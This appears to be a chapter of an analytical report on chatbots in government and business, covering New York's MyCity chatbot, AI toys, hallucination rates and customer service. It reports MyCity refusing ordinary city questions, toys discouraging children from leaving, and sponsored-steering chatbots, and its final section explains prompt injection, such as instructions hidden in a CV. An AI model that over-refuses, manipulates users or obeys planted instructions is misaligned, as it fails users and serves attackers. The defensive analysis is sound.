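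By then the staff may also have built their routines around the assistant. If going back would cost $100 per employee in retraining and lost time, or $1 million in total, a manager who looks only one year ahead will keep paying for the assistant, because losing $600,000 is cheaper than switching back. After two years the agency would have been better off stopping.

OMB was aware of this danger. In a footnote to its purchasing rules, it lists exclusive discounts among the practices that push agencies to concentrate their spending on one vendor, and suggests that agencies favour suppliers who avoid them. The rules applied to new tenders only from 30 September 2025, after GSA had announced the deals with OpenAI, Google and xAI. GSA also made similar deals with several rival vendors, so an agency unhappy with one assistant could try another. This reduces its dependence on any single company,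 but not on AI assistants in general.

By late 2026 the almost free offers were ending.

| Product | Introductory price | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 | Discounted payment by use from September 2026, through 2028 |
| Claude | $1, extended to 31 October 2026 | 40% discount on payment by use, with no minimum purchase |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | Extended again after the offer expired in mid-November 2026 |

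Will describes OpenAI's new terms in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (2026) and Google's extension in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (2026). Wilkinson describes Anthropic's new terms in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). Even the government's own AI platform, USAi, began charging agencies in September 2026, as Will reported in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (2026).

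Paying by use is probably better than paying a nominal fee. An agency whose staff rarely open the assistant pays very little, and a monthly bill gives someone a reason to ask what the money bought. GSA now advises agencies to set usage limits and review their consumption reports regularly. However, those reports measure how much text staff put through the model, not how useful it was, so an employee who asks it to lengthen an e-mail can add as much to the total as one who uses it to find an error in a contract.

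GSA says OneGov has saved the federal government about $1.68 billion. About $1.4 billion of that comes from AI deals that gave roughly 3.5 million employees access to AI tools, or about $400 per employee. If GSA measured the saving against normal prices, an agency that would never have bought a chatbot at $400 per person saved nothing by getting one for a dollar, although it may have gained a useful tool.

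The dollar deals can still be defended as cheap experiments if agencies measure the results. An agency could give the assistant to a randomly chosen half of a department for three months and compare how long each half takes to do the same kind of work. The introductory year was a good time to do this because the results would have been ready before the price went up.

### New York announces a chatbot

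In October 2023 New York's mayor, Eric Adams, presented a chatbot for business owners, which city auditors say launched in September. It was part of MyCity, a website meant to bring the city's services together. The chatbot used Microsoft's AI service and OpenAI's technology, and drew its answers from more than 2,000 city web pages about permits, regulations and incentives.

There was a real need behind New York City's chatbot. At its launch, according to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2023), Shaw-naé Dixon described opening a restaurant on Staten Island during the pandemic, when getting information required time-consuming visits and forms. Matthew Fraser, the city's chief technology officer, said more than 70% of calls to 311, the city's information line, came from people with a question. A 2022 city law had also called for a one-stop online portal for small businesses.

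The law called for a single place to find information, which a well-organised website can provide. The job was also much smaller than on GOV.UK, which has more than 700,000 pages. Ten people who each checked and rewrote four pages a day could finish 2,000 pages in fifty working days.

A mayor can attract more press by announcing a chatbot than by announcing rewritten web pages. Mayor Adams called the city's new AI plan "the first of its kind" for a major American city, and Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, promised owners "no more Googling". When reporters asked what the chatbot had cost so far, Fraser said the city would follow up and that running costs would depend on use, while Adams said that friendlier access to government was "priceless".

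The AI plan included a method to help agencies decide whether a tool is the right technology for a task, according to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023). The city had not yet developed this method when it announced the plan and the chatbot on the same day.

Adams also promised that people would get "accurate and correct information", because the chatbot could use only the city's pages. This restriction is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy. The language model still writes the answer itself, and it can pick the wrong page, leave out an exception or fill a gap with something plausible.

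### Advice to break the law

In March 2024 two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, tested New York City's chatbot with questions that a shopkeeper or landlord might ask. It replied that businesses could take workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Both business practices are illegal in New York, and landlords can refuse vouchers only in rare circumstances, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*.

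The Associated Press found more errors the following week. *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) reports that the chatbot said an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, and that a restaurant could still serve cheese with rat bites. The cheese answer became the famous example, but few restaurant owners would have believed it. The answers on tips and vouchers were more dangerous because they sound like ordinary regulations. Following them would also have harmed some waiters and tenants who had never used the chatbot.

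The reporters' tests show that the chatbot's errors were easy to find. If it got one ordinary question in ten wrong, and staff had written fifty such questions and checked the answers before launch, the chance of finding no errors would have been 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The tests can't give an error rate, because the reporters chose the questions, and they don't show how many owners acted on a wrong answer.

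The city kept the chatbot online and strengthened the warnings. It now described the chatbot on the page as "a beta product" and told visitors to double-check its answers through the links provided and not to use them as legal or professional advice. But when The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes. A business owner who followed the warning would have had to read the linked city pages anyway, which was the work the chatbot was supposed to save.

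Adams admitted that some answers were wrong but defended the public release. "Anyone that knows technology knows this is how it's done," he said, adding that only fearful people would abandon a tool because it did not yet work. His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared the chatbot to the map service MapQuest in its early days. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the approach "reckless and irresponsible".

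The mayor was right that some faults appear only when real people ask questions. But the city could have let its own 311 staff use the chatbot first, since they hear such questions all day and are more likely than a business owner to recognise a wrong answer. MapQuest is a poor comparison because a driver who reaches a dead end knows the directions were wrong, while an employer who keeps workers' tips on the chatbot's advice may find out only when a worker complains.

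Kim was aware of the danger before the newsrooms published their tests. At a panel that March, he mentioned the Air Canada case and said, "That can't happen to government."

In the summer of 2024 the city replaced the chatbot's model, GPT-3.5, with the more capable GPT-4. At a council hearing, councilmember Jennifer Gutiérrez said people had still been getting inaccurate answers to basic questions the week before. Fraser replied that the city had looked up every time someone had asked one of the publicised questions, and had found few bad answers apart from those in the news, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot*. In March 2025 the city extended the chatbot to general questions about its services, using material from 311.

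### What the auditors found

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*, published in December 2025, provided the next detailed evidence. The audit covered the whole MyCity project, on which the Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) had spent more than $100 million. The chatbot was a small part of that project.

By 2025 the chatbot often failed in a different way, by declining to answer. When people asked about rubbish collection, business licences or cash assistance, it replied that its knowledge was limited to New York City government topics, even though these are city government topics. In OTI's own analysis, the chatbot had failed to answer 23 of 48 questions that it should have been able to answer, including who the current mayor was.

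A refusal is safer than illegal advice because the person knows to look elsewhere. Refusing questions also makes it easier for a chatbot to keep its rate of false statements low. OTI said the chatbot had "nearly zero hallucinations", meaning false or fabricated answers, but this could be true even if the chatbot isn't much help.

The auditors also found that small changes in wording, or none at all, could decide whether someone got an answer. The chatbot refused to answer when they asked where a restaurant could put its rubbish, then gave a detailed reply when they repeated the identical question. A question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" failed, but the chatbot answered when they changed the phrase to "5 year old kid". Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also made a difference. The auditors worried that this would put people with learning disabilities or limited English at a disadvantage.

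OTI replied that answers from generative AI may vary. This is a weak excuse for the summer-camp failure, because a search engine easily handles a change in word order. The reply also casts doubt on OTI's monitoring, because the monitoring report for August 2025 recorded no inconsistent answers.

OTI and the auditors disagreed about the chatbot's accuracy mainly because they divided by different totals. OTI claimed that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate, based on the number of "user prompts recorded", which seems to mean questions for which the system stored a reply. The auditors divided by all the questions people had asked, which lowered the rates for August 2025 to between 84.8% and 92.7%. At about 1,100 questions a month, 95% accuracy would mean 55 failures, while the auditors' range would mean between 80 and 167.

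Both versions rely on OTI's own judgement of which answers were right, so neither is an independent test of accuracy. The auditors' version may also be too harsh if some of the extra questions were nonsense, or if people closed the window before a reply arrived. OTI's version is too generous, since it leaves out answers that OTI marked as having "room for improvement".

### Fifty complaints, two percentages

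Users asked the chatbot more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, but only 70 people clicked "thumbs up" or "thumbs down", and 50 of them chose "thumbs down". The auditors reported 71% negative feedback, whereas OTI said negative feedback stayed around 2.25% of all responses. Both figures probably refer to the same 50 "thumbs down" clicks, which are 71% of the 70 ratings and about 2.3% of 2,200 questions.

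As the auditors pointed out, OTI counted everyone who didn't click as satisfied. But the auditors' percentage covers only the 3% who did click, and annoyed people are probably more likely to rate an answer. If dissatisfied users were ten times as likely to click, the 50 negative and 20 positive ratings would imply that about 20% of all users were dissatisfied. If both groups were equally likely to click, the figure would be 71%. Seventy self-selected ratings can't show which is closer, but even 20% would be a poor result for a service people consult about the law.

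OTI disagreed with all seven of the auditors' recommendations. In its written response, which the New York City Comptroller published with the audit, it complained of "isolated examples without proportional context". The complaint is partly fair, because the rubbish and summer-camp questions show that the chatbot could be inconsistent but not how often. OTI also said it already probed the chatbot for weaknesses, and as evidence gave the auditors a one-page summary of a test from 2023.

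The auditors found that, before MyCity, websites such as the one for 311 already collected information on starting and running a business and directed people to the right agency. They said MyCity largely rebranded such sites or sent people to them. OTI replied that its new business site was much more than a rebranding, because it gathered hundreds of regulations in one place and had guided menus ("wizards") that tailored the information to each business. If OTI is right, its website was a strong alternative to its own chatbot.

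### What each question cost

Zohran Mamdani, who succeeded Adams as mayor in January 2026, announced the end of the chatbot that month at a press conference about a $12 billion budget gap. He called it "functionally unusable" and said it had been costing the previous administration around half a million dollars. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, a member of his transition team had seen the news coverage and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money. The chatbot was offline by 4 February 2026. Its page said the beta test had ended and directed visitors to the city's main website.

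Half a million dollars is about 0.004% of the budget gap, so closing the chatbot, like launching it, was useful partly as an announcement. Mamdani acknowledged that the closure would not balance the budget and presented the chatbot as an example of careless spending.

People asked the chatbot 2,200 questions in two months, a rate of about 13,200 a year. If the $500,000 was a yearly cost, each question cost about $38. But Mamdani did not say what period he meant, and he may have been describing a one-off expense, since The Markup notes that building the chatbot's foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. If the $500,000 covered the chatbot's whole life of about 28 months, and people asked questions at the same rate throughout, each question cost about $16.

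For comparison, suppose an employee costs the city $60 an hour and spends ten minutes on each question. Each answer costs $10, and the employee can ask what the caller needs. The chatbot looks expensive on either reading, mostly because so few people used it. If it had answered 100,000 questions a year for $500,000, each answer would have cost $5.

New York has more than 200,000 small businesses, so 13,200 questions a year is about one for every fifteen businesses, even though the chatbot by then also covered general city services. Two summer months may not represent the whole year. Visitors also had to get past the warnings, and in OTI's tests the chat feature took more than 24 seconds to load. Low use therefore shows that few people wanted this chatbot, but it is weaker evidence about demand for a good one.

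### Slower and simpler alternatives

Other cities had been more cautious. In Los Angeles, the chief information officer, Ted Ross, said the city closely curated the content of its chatbots, which did not use large language models. A scripted bot can't invent a rule, although it can repeat an outdated one that someone forgot to change. It will probably also leave more questions unanswered, but by 2025 New York's chatbot was declining many ordinary questions too.

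A city that wants a language model can release it in stages. OMB's rules for federal agencies, which don't bind New York, let a pilot of high-impact AI skip the usual safeguards if it is limited in scale and duration, the Chief AI Officer approves it, and people can opt out where possible. New York also called its chatbot a pilot, but opened it to everyone and kept it running for more than two years. OTI told the auditors that it had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta testing.

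In a staged release, the agencies responsible for each rule would first write test questions and mark the chatbot's answers. Fifty questions are enough to expose a chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time, but showing that one is reliable takes far more. A chatbot with a 1% error rate would still answer 300 questions without a mistake about 5% of the time, so 300 correct answers in a row make it only fairly likely that the true rate is below 1%. After these tests, the 311 staff could use the chatbot while taking calls, and then a few hundred business owners could try it. At each stage, the city could compare the results with its search page and stop if the chatbot did no better.

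The auditors judged the childcare portal to be the only part of MyCity that improved people's experience. It is an online form for childcare assistance, which parents had previously applied for on paper. By October 2025 it had received 140,760 applications, or about 4,500 a month since its launch in March 2023. OTI says about 81% of childcare applications now come through it.

But 65,369 of those applications, or 46%, came from people who were ineligible. The auditors wanted the form to warn applicants when the child's age or the household's income appeared to rule them out. OTI objected that state law leaves eligibility decisions to social services agencies, that there are exceptions for homelessness and special needs, and that a warning might discourage people who qualify. The auditors replied that a warning would not determine eligibility. A warning that listed the exceptions and let people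 continue would address most of OTI's concerns.

Such a warning needs only a few fixed rules in ordinary software. If it had spared one in ten of the ineligible applicants an hour of paperwork, it would have saved about 2,500 hours a year. To match that, the chatbot would have had to save users more than eleven minutes per question, including those it refused to answer.

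## How can an unneeded chatbot harm the people who use it?

New York's childcare form mostly harms people by wasting their time on applications that were bound to fail. A chatbot's possible harms are harder to limit because its language model can produce text on almost any subject, whatever the service is for, which can cause trouble even if nobody attacks the chatbot.

### A recipe bot that accepted anything

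In June 2023 the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave released a bot to help shoppers use up leftovers. Shoppers typed in a few ingredients and it wrote a recipe using only those, according to Newshub's *Pak'nSave's AI meal bot suggests recipes for toxic gas and poisonous meals* (2023). Irish Examiner's *Supermarket AI meal planner app suggests recipe* describes how some people typed in inedible household products and the bot wrote recipes for those too, including one that would have produced a deadly gas.

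Pak'nSave first blamed a small minority of customers for using its recipe bot inappropriately. That is partly fair, since people who enter cleaning products as ingredients are usually testing the bot. Nobody is known to have been hurt, but anyone can use a supermarket's website, including children and people who can't read the label on a bottle. The chain later warned customers to use their own judgement before eating anything the bot suggested.

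Museum of Failure's *AI Meal Planner* reports that programmers then replaced the text box with a fixed list of real supermarket items. This works better than a warning because a person can check the list. If it has 500 items, somebody can read it in an afternoon and remove anything poisonous, whereas there are about 255 billion ways to choose five items, far too many to test. A model can still give unsafe cooking instructions, such as too short a cooking time for chicken.

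The simpler alternative is a search page that finds recipes by ingredient, all written by cooks. It would have no recipe for someone with half a cabbage, two figs and a tin of sardines, which is the kind of problem the bot was meant to solve. Solving that problem probably isn't worth a new risk of poisoning, at least if users can type in anything.

### A teddy bear after ten minutes

Customers gave the recipe bot its dangerous ingredients, but chatbots in children's toys have raised dangerous subjects with much less prompting. In late 2025 the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer organisation, examined four AI toys. One was Kumma, a plush bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy. Combs (2025) reports that it gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and discussed sexual topics in conversations that lasted more than ten minutes. According to PIRG's report, as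 quoted by FlowingData (2025), one toy brought up sexual ideas that the testers had not mentioned, and two sometimes discouraged the testers from leaving.

Hinduja (2026) recounts in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* that Kumma's safeguards held at first but broke down over a longer exchange. One likely reason is that a language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, so the maker's opening instructions become a smaller share of the text it works from. Longer conversations also carry more risk even when the safeguards don't weaken. If a toy has a 1% chance of saying something unsuitable in each exchange, the chance of this happening at least once in sixty exchanges is 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%. A tester who restarts the toy after each question would rate it as 99% safe, which understates the risk to a child who talks to it all afternoon.

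OpenAI and FoloToy responded quickly after PIRG published its findings. OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). Futurism's *Not Playing Around* reports that FoloToy had promised to withdraw only the Kumma bear, but then suspended sales of all its products and began a safety audit of the whole range. It later changed the bear.

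Children already talk to ordinary teddy bears, and a toy that plays recorded phrases can answer back, but there is some demand for AI versions. CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 1,004 parents with children aged eight or under, in which a combined 49% had bought an AI toy or were considering one. Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored New York's law on AI toys, blames a "rush to sell these toys", in the words of the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026).

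Two states have now banned such toys for several years.

| State | Signed | Length of ban | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 10 September 2026 | Four years | Chatbot toys for children under 16 |
| New York | 24 November 2026 | Five years | Toys with built-in, internet-connected chatbots |

The California State Senate passed the state's bill unanimously and the Assembly passed it 74 to 1. GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) records the governor's approval. New York's ban on AI chatbot toys starts after the holiday shopping season and carries penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation, according to *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026). Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* reports that a similar bill is before Congress and that a Maryland bill to regulate the toys died.

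Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, opposed California's ban. Researchers know very little about how children use AI toys, and he expects them to know little more in 2031 if nobody can sell the toys. He thinks public scrutiny works better, as it did with Kumma. His argument about research is reasonable, though scientists could still study toys that families already own. His argument about safety is less convincing, because FoloToy withdrew the bear only after selling it to the public, and PIRG can't hold long conversations with every toy on the market. The ban's supporters want time to write safety standards, but Hinduja will have been right if legislators don't use it for that.

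### How often models guess

People are more likely to believe and act on a false answer from an institution's own chatbot than from a general one. If ChatGPT gets an airline's refund policy wrong, the customer may suspect that it lacks accurate information about the airline. But the airline's chatbot answers under the airline's name, and most customers will assume that the airline knows its own rules. This is why MyCity's errors about tips and tenants mattered so much.

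Current models still make up answers, though some do it far more than others. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Among the questions a model did not answer correctly, the firm counts how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In November 2026 the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* gave a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, from late October, gave the other three rates below.

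| Model | Share of unknown answers on which it guessed | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions if it knew 80% (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 118 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 22 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 8 |

The 59% applies only to questions whose answers Astra does not know. If it knew the answers to 800 of 1,000 questions, it would guess wrongly on 59% of the other 200, giving 118 wrong answers, or about 12% of the total.

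Some models know more than others, but the table is calculated as if they all knew the same amount. Suppose one model knows 95% of the answers and guesses on 59% of the rest. It gives about 30 wrong answers per 1,000 questions. Another model knows only 60% and guesses on 11% of the rest, so it gives 44 wrong answers. The model that guesses more readily makes fewer mistakes and leaves only about 20 questions unanswered, compared with 356 for the other. An operator needs to know both how much a model knows about the subject and how often it guesses.

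Most of that knowledge can come from the operator. Company chatbots usually search the company's documents and pass the relevant passages to the model along with the customer's question, which engineers call grounding. The model then mainly has to read those passages, so a test of what it remembers is a poor predictor of how well an airline's chatbot will explain the baggage rules.

The guessing rate matters again when the documents don't cover a question. Suppose they cover 900 of 1,000 questions, and the model can't answer any of the other 100 correctly on its own. At their guessing rates from the test, Astra would make up about 59 answers and Argon about 4. An instruction to answer only from the documents would probably reduce both numbers, but a chatbot grounded in documents can still make mistakes, as MyCity's wrong answers showed.

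Links to sources help people who open them, but *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) points out that references can also make an answer look as if someone has already checked it.

How often false answers lead to harm is not known. *Ask ChatGPT* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) cites a survey on Americans' use of AI chatbots for information and advice, in which 70% of users called ChatGPT helpful and 10% said that following its guidance had harmed them. That is a large share of users, but the share of answers that caused harm could be much smaller. If each user had asked for advice 200 times, and each person who was harmed was harmed once, one answer in 2,000 would have been harmful. The survey also misses people who never discovered the mistake.

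### Keeping people from someone who can help

*Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how an anonymous New Yorker told the city about yelling at a pharmacy's AI phone system for more than four minutes just to leave a message. The message contained information the pharmacy had requested to fill a prescription. The caller did not insist on speaking to a person and said a voicemail inbox would be enough.

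A chatbot can harm a customer even when it is polite and accurate. For example, it may be unable to approve a refund, and the customer may be unable to find anyone who can. If the customer gives up, that raises the containment rate, which is the share of conversations that end without reaching a human agent.

The best-known figures come from Gartner (2023). Customers who used a chatbot got 58% of returns and cancellations resolved, but only 17% of billing disputes. Yet they were only 2% more likely to use a chatbot for a return than for a dispute, which suggests they couldn't tell in advance where it would help. New York City's consumer agency cited both resolution rates in October 2026, when it proposed new rules on automated customer service.

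These rates are less reliable than their long use suggests. Gartner surveyed 497 customers between December 2022 and February 2023, when ChatGPT was new, so hardly any of the company chatbots they had used can have run on a large language model. The rates also cover anyone who used a chatbot "at some stage", so an employee may have solved some of the problems. Only 8% of customers had used a chatbot in their latest contact with customer service. If that is 8% of the 497, it is about 40 people, and the 17% could be one person out of six. Gartner did not publish the size of each group.

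Billing disputes are also hard to settle through any channel, because the company often believes it is owed the money. Without the same figures for customers who phoned, nobody can tell how much of the gap the chatbot causes.

Newer surveys don't settle the matter. In December 2023 Gartner asked 5,728 customers about self-service, which includes help pages as well as chatbots, and found that it fully resolved only 14% of problems, and 36% of those that customers called "very simple" (BizTechReports' *Gartner Survey Finds Only 14% of Customer Service Issues Are Fully Resolved*). The simpler tool therefore can't be assumed to work. In a YouGov survey of more than 4,700 people in North America and the UK, 46% said AI customer service rarely or never succeeds, according to Customer Experience Dive's *Consumers prefer talking to people in customer service*. Pegasystems, which sells customer-service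 software, paid for the survey. The Qualtrics survey, in which nearly one in five users of AI customer service saw no benefit, is from 2025, recent enough to include chatbots that run on language models. None of these surveys separates returns from billing disputes, and neither do Gartner's releases on its 2026 survey.

Suppose every customer spends five minutes with the chatbot, and a customer whose problem it solves avoids a fifteen-minute call. If the old rates were right and the chatbot had solved the problems alone, it would save customers time on returns but waste their time on disputes.

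| For 10,000 contacts (invented times) | Returns | Billing disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot solves the problem | 5,800 | 1,700 |
| Time saved on calls | 1,450 hours | 425 hours |
| Time spent with the chatbot | 833 hours | 833 hours |
| Net effect on customers | 617 hours saved | 408 hours lost |

A company could avoid most of the loss by sending billing disputes straight to its staff. The figures leave out the money at stake in a dispute and the customers who give up before reaching anyone.

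New York City's proposal would allow chatbots but require businesses to tell people that they are talking to a machine. If a business offered no way to reach a person, the city would presume that it had broken the rule unless it could show otherwise. Customers would be able to join a queue for a person in a single step, such as pressing 0. If nobody was available, the business could offer an alternative, such as a callback or voicemail. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) quotes Samuel Levine, the city's consumer commissioner, as saying that companies "hid behind technology to ignore customer complaints". The rule also covers older telephone menus, which is sensible because people were getting stuck in those before AI.

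Businesses would also have to report how many contacts their systems resolved without a transfer, and how many came from people who had already contacted them in the previous 72 hours. The second number would include some cases where the system failed to help a customer but didn't transfer them, though it would miss customers who never came back.

California will go further from 1 January 2027, when businesses must try to connect a customer with a person within 15 minutes or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). That is a long wait for a question about a parcel, though many telephone queues are longer.

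### Why people follow a fluent answer

People trusted chatbots too readily long before language models existed. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a therapist chatbot that used rules to match patterns in what people typed. Users knew it was a simple program, yet it still gave them an illusion of empathy, which troubled Weizenbaum. The effect therefore can't come entirely from the quality of modern AI.

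*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports a recent experiment in which 2,012 people each chose a book from a catalogue. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. People who used an ordinary search page with promoted listings chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. Among those a chatbot tried to persuade, 61.2% chose one. Most of them did not notice the steering, and a "Sponsored" label made no significant difference.

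The chatbot had instructions to promote these books, and a sponsored book may be good, so the experiment doesn't show how often people believe a false statement about their rights. But 41 points above chance is a very large effect. A search page shows the alternatives next to each other, whereas a chatbot selects which ones to mention and gives reasons for the one it recommends. This can also happen without a sponsor, as with Tripadvisor's cheerful summaries.

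A more accurate chatbot isn't necessarily safer, because people may check its answers less. As a hypothetical example, suppose a chatbot gets 5% of its answers wrong and 60% of users check, so 2% of answers are both wrong and unchecked. If a better model gets only 3% wrong, but users trust it more and only 20% check, then 2.4% are wrong and unchecked. A large enough improvement would outweigh the loss of caution. If the error rate fell to 1%, users would be better off than with the original chatbot even if they never checked.

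### The case against making everything a chatbot

Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues want the industry to stop treating the chatbot as the standard form of AI. They observe that AI used to come mostly in specialised tools, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and FourCastNet, which predicts the weather. Since ChatGPT, companies have concentrated on general assistants that answer questions about everything in the same window.

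Ghosh and colleagues argue that because a chatbot normally gives one confident answer where a search engine gives a list of sources, users see fewer points of view and have more trouble judging what the model left out. Arguing with the answer takes skill and often changes little. In their account, people gradually get used to receiving finished answers and lose practice at framing problems and weighing evidence, while employers make the tools hard to avoid. The demand then draws more money into data centres, which concentrates economic power and damages the environment. They want more tools built for particular tasks, a wider variety of designs and stronger institutional safeguards.

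Some of these harms have more to do with AI models than with chatbots. A deepfake does the same damage whether someone makes it in a chat or an image editor, although the chat makes it easier. Data centres would also use a lot of power if everybody had specialised tools instead. The argument is strongest for harms that depend on conversation itself, especially those that arise because a chatbot gives a single answer that is difficult to challenge.

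Their paper explicitly excludes customer-service bots and other conversational programs with limited domains, and much of it does not apply to them. A customer who asks whether a shop accepts returns after 30 days needs one correct answer rather than a variety of perspectives, and loses no important skill by letting a chatbot look up the rule.

Other parts do apply, sometimes more strongly. People who dislike ChatGPT can usually close it, but a customer who needs a prescription has to use whatever the pharmacy has installed. It is also harder to challenge an answer when the company provides no way to reach its staff. The worry about hidden alternatives applies almost unchanged to choices without a single right answer, such as which hotel to book.

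The exclusion also depends on a service bot's domain being limited in practice. Pak'nSave's bot had a narrow purpose, but its text box accepted anything, and the Chevrolet dealer's chatbot wrote computer code. In such cases the limit exists mainly in the operator's description of the product, and the underlying system is the sort of general assistant that Ghosh and colleagues criticise.

### What it costs to make a chatbot safer

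Operators can reduce all of these harms. To limit made-up answers, they can choose a model that guesses less, since guessing rates range from 4% to 59% across models. They can also narrow the chatbot's scope with ordinary software, as Pak'nSave did with its list. Gartner advises companies to start with the kinds of problem a chatbot has been shown to solve and to expand only when it is reliable. It also recommends a design in which the language model identifies what the customer wants and traditional automation completes the transaction, so the model can't invent a refund.

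A visible route to an employee helps with nearly all the other problems. People can use it to check a doubtful answer or to get help when the chatbot can't act. If the chatbot passes on what the customer has already told it, the time they spent is not entirely wasted. A route to an employee doesn't help a child alone with a toy, or anyone who is sure of a wrong answer and sees no reason to ask.

Safer designs cost money, and some remove the saving that justified the chatbot. Suppose a company spends $400,000 a year on a chatbot and saves $6 for each call it avoids. Of 100,000 contacts a year, 80,000 end without a call, which saves $480,000 and leaves a gain of $80,000. The company then adds a clear button for reaching a person, and 20,000 more customers call. The saving falls to $360,000, and the chatbot loses $40,000 a year. If most of those 20,000 customers had previously given up, most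 of the earlier gain came from people the chatbot had failed to help.

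## How does adding a chatbot create new ways to attack a system?

The recipe bot, the teddy bear and the pharmacy's phone line caused trouble without anyone trying to break in. A chatbot can also give attackers openings that a form doesn't have. Resetting a forgotten password is a good task for comparing the two because the form version is so simple.

A typical password reset form asks for a username, looks up the account and sends a link to the e-mail address on file. The visitor can't choose where the link goes, so a stranger who enters someone else's username only causes an unwanted e-mail. But anyone who gets into the mailbox also gets the account, and a customer who no longer has the old address gets no help. A chatbot could help that customer, but it can also introduce five things that the form lacks.

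| What the chatbot adds | What the form has instead | What an attacker may gain |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text input | One field for a username | Endless ways to phrase a request, most of them untested |
| A model that cannot reliably tell instructions from data | Fixed steps | A chance to change what the program does |
| Permission to act, such as changing an address or paying a refund | Permission to send one kind of e-mail | Use of everything the chatbot is able to do |
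| Stored conversations | A line in a log | Names, birth dates, complaints, sometimes passwords |
| An outside supplier that holds access tokens | Often no supplier | A way into many companies through one |

Few chatbots have all five. One that only explains a shop's opening hours may have just the first two, and an attacker who takes control of it can do little more than make it write something embarrassing.

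Even that chatbot costs money each time it replies. At one cent a reply, a million junk messages would add $10,000 to the operator's bill, while a form could process them for almost nothing. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that ranks software security risks, calls this problem unbounded consumption. Unbounded consumption moved from tenth to sixth in the August 2026 edition of OWASP's list for language-model applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

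### Can anyone eliminate prompt injection?

A developer who builds a chatbot writes instructions for the model, for example to help customers with their bookings. The software combines these instructions with the customer's message, and often with documents or e-mails, into one piece of text for the model. Prompt injection works because nothing in that text reliably marks where the developer's instructions end. An attacker can type instructions into the chat or plant them where the model will read them later. A job applicant might hide an instruction in a CV that a recruiter's model will score.

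Web forms once had a similar problem, called SQL injection after the language used for database commands. Some websites built a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor could type something that the database would run as part of the command. This caused a decade of breaches. It is now rare because programs can reliably prevent it by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text.

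In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that the cure for SQL injection does not work for language models. A model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Developers can train it to prioritize the operator's instructions, label outside text, or try to detect attacks. These measures make an attack harder, but David C thinks there may never be a complete fix. Blocking known phrases is especially weak, because an attacker can reword them.

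Models have improved since then, but the official advice has stayed much the same. In its August 2026 list, OWASP tells designers to assume that somebody will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model can do and what its output can reach. Later that month, the NCSC published interim advice for organisations that run AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice warns against relying solely on safeguards built into the model.

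A high success rate in blocking attacks may not be enough, because an attacker can try again. Suppose a chatbot resists 99.9% of attempts. Somebody who makes 3,000 different attempts gets through at least once with a chance of 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%. If the operator notices the failures and cuts the visitor off after 20, the chance falls to about 2%. David C recommends detailed logging for this reason, since attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed attempts leave traces. (A patient attacker can open new accounts, so the real figure would be somewhere in between.)

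Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone with fewer privileges tricks it into using its own. Ordinary confused deputies can be repaired, but in a post, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the chatbot's tools. David C also repeats a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

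The rule is strict for password resets because people who are locked out have not yet proved who they are, so the system has to treat them as strangers. A chatbot that follows the rule can explain the process patiently and in any language, but like the form, it can only send an e-mail to the address on file. A friendlier conversation does not prove identity, so the customer whose e-mail address no longer works still needs some other proof.

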